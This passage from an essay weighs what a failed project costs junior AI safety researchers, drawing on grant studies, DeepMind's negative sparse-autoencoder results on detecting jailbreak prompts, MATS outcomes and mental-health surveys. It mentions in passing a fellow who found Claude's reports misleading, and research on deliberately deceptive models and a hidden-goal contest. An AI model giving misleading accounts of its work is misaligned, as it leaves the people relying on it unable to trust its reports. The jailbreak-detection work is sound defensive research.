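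Nanda's habits of writing down predictions and holding post-mortems look more useful in this light, because they make researchers pay attention to results they might prefer to forget. The finding about other people's failures is also a reason to review a failed project with a colleague, who has less to feel threatened by. The research also connects two claims that the mentors make separately. If people learn less because failure threatens their self-image, then a researcher who doesn't see failure as a judgment of themselves should learn more from it. Participants learned less from failure even when they had an incentive to learn, but they were answering short quiz questions. A researcher who has spent weeks on an experiment may pay closer attention to why it failed.

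### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied the effects of a setback over ten years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores grant proposals and mostly funds those that score better than a cutoff. Scientists just either side of the cutoff are very similar, so the researchers could compare them almost as if chance had decided who got the money. They looked at applications from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. There were 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of eleven measures, including their earlier publications and their institutions' reputations. The winners' grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

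Many applicants who narrowly missed a grant left the NIH system. A year later, the proportion still applying for or receiving NIH grants was 11.2 percentage points lower than among the winners, and after seven years the gap was 11.8 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of permanently leaving the system within ten years.

Those who stayed did better than the winners. They published about as many papers, but 16.1% of their papers in the first five years were hits (among the 5% most cited in their field and year), compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The gap was similar in the next five years. They did this despite receiving about $290,000 less NIH funding per person in the first five years.

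Some of the gap may exist because weaker scientists gave up after a rejection, which raised the average of those who remained, but this apparently doesn't explain all of it. Wang and colleagues compared the earlier records of the near misses and winners who stayed, and found no difference. They also removed winners from the data until both groups had lost the same proportion of people, choosing those with many papers and few hits so that the remaining winners would look as good as possible. The near misses still had the higher hit rate. The evidence is weaker for the number of hits per person, because that difference was no longer significant when they combined this removal with their main statistical method for isolating cause and effect.

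The researchers also don't know what caused the improvement. They checked whether near misses had changed topic, moved institution or found better collaborators, and none of these explained the gap. The near misses may have learned from the rejection, or they may just have worked harder.

None of this shows that failure is good for people. The advantage belongs only to those who stayed, and a rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that 90 of every 100 winners stayed active and 79 of every 100 near misses did, and that each of them published ten papers. At the hit rates above, the winners would produce about 120 hits and the near misses about 127. The near-miss group would have gained seven hit papers and lost eleven more scientists. (Some of those who left may have been happy elsewhere. The study measured citations and careers, not how anyone felt.)

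A near miss is also an unusually encouraging failure, because the reviewers thought the proposal almost good enough to fund. A fellow whose first project has failed may have no such sign that they are close. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell how far their findings extend beyond near misses, and they warn against using them to justify putting obstacles in young scientists' way. They also leave open which scientists are most likely to give up after a setback, which a mentor would need to know to decide who needs help.

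## What does a failed project cost a junior safety researcher?

A junior researcher can learn a lot from a failed project but leave a programme with no successful results to show. How much that matters depends on whether other people give credit for negative results and how soon the researcher has to apply for the next post.

### Whether a negative result earns credit

Nanda writes that it can be hard to admit to himself that his results are negative, but that he has had "nothing but positive feedback" for publishing them. He credits this to the healthy culture of mechanistic interpretability. His guide for newcomers adds that a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result is much better than a poorly supported positive one, and that he often thinks well of people who publish the former. He chooses fellows and hires researchers, so his opinion is some evidence of how a failed project affects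 a junior researcher's prospects. But his experience is of one field, and as the head of a DeepMind team he probably gets kinder feedback than a newcomer would.

Steinhardt argues that one failed attempt rules out little. If so, a report of failure is worth publishing mainly when the researcher can say what caused the failure, or at least which causes they have excluded.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, published negative results about sparse autoencoders, a tool their team had put years' worth of effort into. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept a person can understand, but this is hard to check directly because nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. The team reasoned that if the tool worked, it should help with a task people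 already cared about. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those that use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply.

The team compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2, an open model from Google. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the activations at one point in the model. The other, a sparse detector, could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. The team trained both on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, which included jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected the linear probe to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and the sparse detector to handle new jailbreaks better because it would rely on the few concepts that mattered.

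The opposite happened. The linear probe would score a harmful prompt from the new examples higher than a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. Detectors that used a single feature did worse. Those that used five or more were almost perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on the new examples.

The team then tested whether their autoencoders had done poorly because they had learned from ordinary text rather than conversations. Further training on chat data improved the detectors, but they did not catch up. The team also reported a success in using the features to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, which meant a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

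They could not say why the tool had failed. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, or the autoencoder might have failed to learn it. They would not have changed direction because of this result alone, but other groups had found similar problems on other tasks. They gave autoencoder research a lower priority and turned to other projects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive.

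A moderator of the forum LessWrong promoted the post and praised it for reporting negative results and drawing well-calibrated conclusions from them. Marks, who led the hidden-goal contest that Nanda admires, was grateful for the experiments but disputed the conclusion. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the result was evidence about the limits of interpretability in general. In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results helped to show what autoencoders are useful for. They say autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know about, but are especially good for discovering ones they don't.

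A junior author could not count on the same reception. The DeepMind team had built and released autoencoders of their own, so readers had reason to think they had used the tool properly and had not wanted it to fail. Many other researchers were also using it and needed to know the result. When a fellow reports that a method they invented doesn't work, readers may suspect a bug, and nobody else was going to try the method anyway. Even the DeepMind team did not think their results suited a paper and published them as informal notes, which is easier to do with a permanent job. A junior researcher can still copy the team's choice of a popular method and a strong baseline, so that a negative result would interest other people.

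### What mentors look for

Perez tells researchers that every experiment is a win, but his criteria for collaborators give 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly. Speed of implementation accounts for 45 of those 70 points. Someone does very well on speed if they discuss an idea with Perez one day and bring him a result the next, whether positive or negative. The other 25 points are for getting things to work, where Perez wants a method that beats existing ones after some iteration. A fellow whose experiments all come back negative would do badly on this part, however much they learned.

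Perez offers the weights as a rough guide to an ideal. He thinks most people could do well on these criteria after 6 to 18 months of trying, and says he was still slow at implementing ideas about six months into his own research. That is reassuring for researchers who doubt their talent, but the main phase of MATS lasts only about three months, which is shorter than even his low estimate.

Nanda's guide calls good public work "your best credential" and says that a record of finished projects gives people who are hiring the best evidence of research skill. His own selection process partly tests whether a short project works out. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he describes a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates, which ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight go on to the main phase, chosen largely on their sprint work. Elsewhere he advises newcomers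 to drop most projects at the end of a sprint and start another, but a candidate whose sprint fails in this phase doesn't get a second one. Nanda warns that some people find the competition very stressful.

He does several things to limit the loss. He designed the initial application, a research task of about 12 hours, to be useful to people he rejects, and he says his ideal applicant gathers evidence both for and against a hypothesis. In an earlier round, he helped eight to ten of the candidates who didn't reach the main phase write papers based on their sprints, and five found other mentors in the programme.

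Other mentors select differently. MATS lists coding tests, work tests, reference checks and interviews, and does not require machine learning experience. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026) is a first-person account by an applicant who had no such experience on their résumé and did poorly on several parts of the process, but still got a place with OpenAI's safety team. For a newcomer, a successful project may therefore matter less for getting into MATS than for getting a job afterwards.

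Mentors could reply that a quick failure is fine because it leaves time for a success. Suppose 30% of ideas are good, and a fellow needs four of the twelve weeks to finish and write up a good one, which leaves eight weeks to find it. If each idea takes four weeks to test, the fellow can try two and has a 51% chance of finding a good one. If each takes one week, the fellow can try eight, and the chance rises to 94%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the fellow has eight ideas that share no flaw. But it shows how a mentor can sincerely welcome failed experiments and still select for results.

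The reply works when an idea fails in week two, but it does not help someone whose project is still failing in week twelve. Even in the better case, about 6% of fellows would be in that position without having done anything wrong.

### A fellow's account of twelve weeks

The fellow who found Claude's reports misleading in early 2026 also said that most MATS fellows worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays, sometimes 14, and worked at weekends too. The fellow's two-person team spent roughly its first five weeks exploring. Every Thursday, the pair met their mentors for just under an hour to present the week's experiments and plan the next week's.

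For the fellow, Thursday was "where experiments went to die and then be reborn again". The fellow found the feedback incredibly valuable but often "a little soul-crushing", because it could reveal that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. A day is a small loss compared with the months that Steinhardt once lost. Still, the failures hurt even though the meetings followed the advice for mentors.

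The fellow also nearly pursued two ideas that other people were already working on, and found out only by chatting to other fellows at dinner. Two near misses in twelve weeks suggest that the risk of being scooped may have grown with the field, although one person's experience cannot refute Perez's claim that researchers are almost never scooped. The risk is probably greater for people outside programmes like MATS, who don't hear about unpublished work.

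The account advises newcomers not to apply for jobs during the main phase, because applications take time and a good reference from a mentor is worth more. This is sensible, especially for someone with little on their CV, but it makes their prospects depend heavily on one project.

The fellow found the hours surprisingly sustainable and largely credited MATS, which provided meals and handled most other chores. Many people there, especially the mentors from Anthropic, seemed to the fellow to be in "war mode", endlessly motivated to work and less interested in anything else. One commenter doubted that anyone could keep this up for years, and thought that working this way might make it harder to judge whether the work was worth doing. Another thought that very hard work leads to burnout only when people do it because of guilt, social pressure or the salary. A third said that every day off felt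 like a trade-off they might come to regret.

The fellow and the first commenter could both be right, since the fellow was describing three months and the commenter was worried about years. War mode could also make failure harder to bear, because someone who has lost interest in friends and bookshops has less to fall back on, particularly if their self-worth already depends on their research.

### What happens after the programme

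How much a failed project hurts a junior researcher also depends on whether they get another chance. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that collects figures on AI safety careers, Kelly Bene puts the acceptance rate at MATS at about 15% in 2024 and 4 to 7% more recently. The comment also reports that about 75% of fellows now continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months. So for most fellows, a project that fails in the main phase doesn't end their time at MATS, although the extension is still a temporary post.

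In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were in jobs or internships on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Just over half had applied for a job since the programme and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. These figures may overstate how well alumni did, because people whose careers had stalled had less reason to reply.

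Some of those who did reply were struggling. One had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met through MATS had helped them enormously. A third said the programme had left them feeling they had no place in the field, though they wondered whether that was useful to learn.

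Kelly Bene summarises what 18 people were doing about five months after the extension described in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. A third were doing independent research, 22% were in doctoral programmes, about 17% worked at established organisations and 17% (only three people) were unemployed. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of posts for the researchers who wanted them.

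These figures show that a MATS fellow has a good chance of staying in the field. None of them separate fellows whose projects failed from those whose projects succeeded, so they don't show how much a failed project lowers that chance.

### What the 2026 survey measured

People discussing mental health in AI safety have accurately quoted three figures from a 2026 survey that was not only about AI safety. In that survey, 60% of respondents had impostor feelings, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Spencer Greenberg, whose team ran the survey, gave all three figures in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

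Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, recruited people for the anonymous survey through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The survey was open to anyone who worked, or used to work, on high-impact problems such as climate change, animal welfare and global health, as well as AI safety. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Respondents were mostly aged about 25 to 45, with less than ten years in their field.

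Respondents chose the difficulties they faced from a list, and the median respondent chose six. Besides impostor feelings and difficulty switching off, 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt, and 54% anxiety or worry. Just over half said such problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. Very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

The invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges, so people who had them were probably more likely to take part. Even in a random sample of this size, a figure of 60% could easily be off by ten percentage points. Choosing "impostor syndrome" from a list also doesn't show how strong the feeling is or how often it occurs.

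The wording of such questions can greatly affect the results. About a third of Greenberg's respondents chose loneliness or isolation from the list. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected* reports a figure of about two thirds among 37 people who worked in AI safety or hoped to, but these respondents rated how often they felt lonely or disconnected, and the figure includes those who answered "sometimes".

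The survey supports the mentors' claim that impostor feelings are common, at least among people willing to answer questions about them. The published results do not show how many respondents had recently had a project fail.

### Catastrophic risk or insecure work?

The subject matter may explain some of the distress. Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed Greenberg, describes people living in a permanent low-grade emergency because they believe that AI might kill everyone. To them, a month on a failed project can feel like time the world could not spare. Perez's reassurance that they learned something does not address this, because they wanted to reduce the danger, not only understand it. Some respondents said that starting concrete work had made them less anxious, so a stalled project could also take away that relief.

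Kelly Bene's less flattering explanation is that AI safety may have reproduced the long hours, competition and uncertain prospects of early academic careers. Academics report similar problems in surveys. In one study of Australian doctoral students, 42% often had impostor thoughts, and in a survey by the journal *Nature*, 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The comparison is rough because Bene used an AI model to find the studies and their questions differed from Greenberg's.

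Another commenter replied that academics suffer from low pay, a surplus of PhDs and a lack of job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if its researchers are just as distressed without those pressures, the subject itself must cause some of the harm. Kelly Bene answered that much of the field does face those pressures. One estimate for 2025 put the number of full-time staff at AI safety organisations at about 1,100, while organisers of training programmes expected to offer between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since many fellowships last only a few months and several people can hold one in the same year, but they are some evidence that temporary work is normal in the field. Postdocs are insecure too, but their contracts usually last for years.

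Kelly Bene does not deny that thinking about catastrophe contributes to the distress, and the survey cannot show how much. A better test would compare people who work on the same risks, some in permanent jobs and some on fellowships. If those on fellowships were much more distressed, job insecurity would be the likelier cause, although anxious people might also find it harder to get permanent jobs.

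If fear and guilt about catastrophe cause most of the harm, advice to individual researchers can help, because they can act on it alone. Greenberg recommends proper rest and small experiments with sources of motivation other than guilt. He compares people who always work at full effort to a runner who sprints for a whole race and gets injured. A mentor could also remind a fellow that the field does not depend on one project.

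If job insecurity causes most of the harm, a fellow who worries about a failed project may be judging the situation correctly. A change of attitude won't create more jobs, and telling the fellow not to worry could leave them less prepared. Longer funding would help more, because one failed project would take up a smaller part of it. Mentors can also help by telling employers how well a fellow ran a project that failed. Nanda says hiring managers mostly trust references from people they know, so a mentor's reference may be the only credible evidence of good work that produced no paper.
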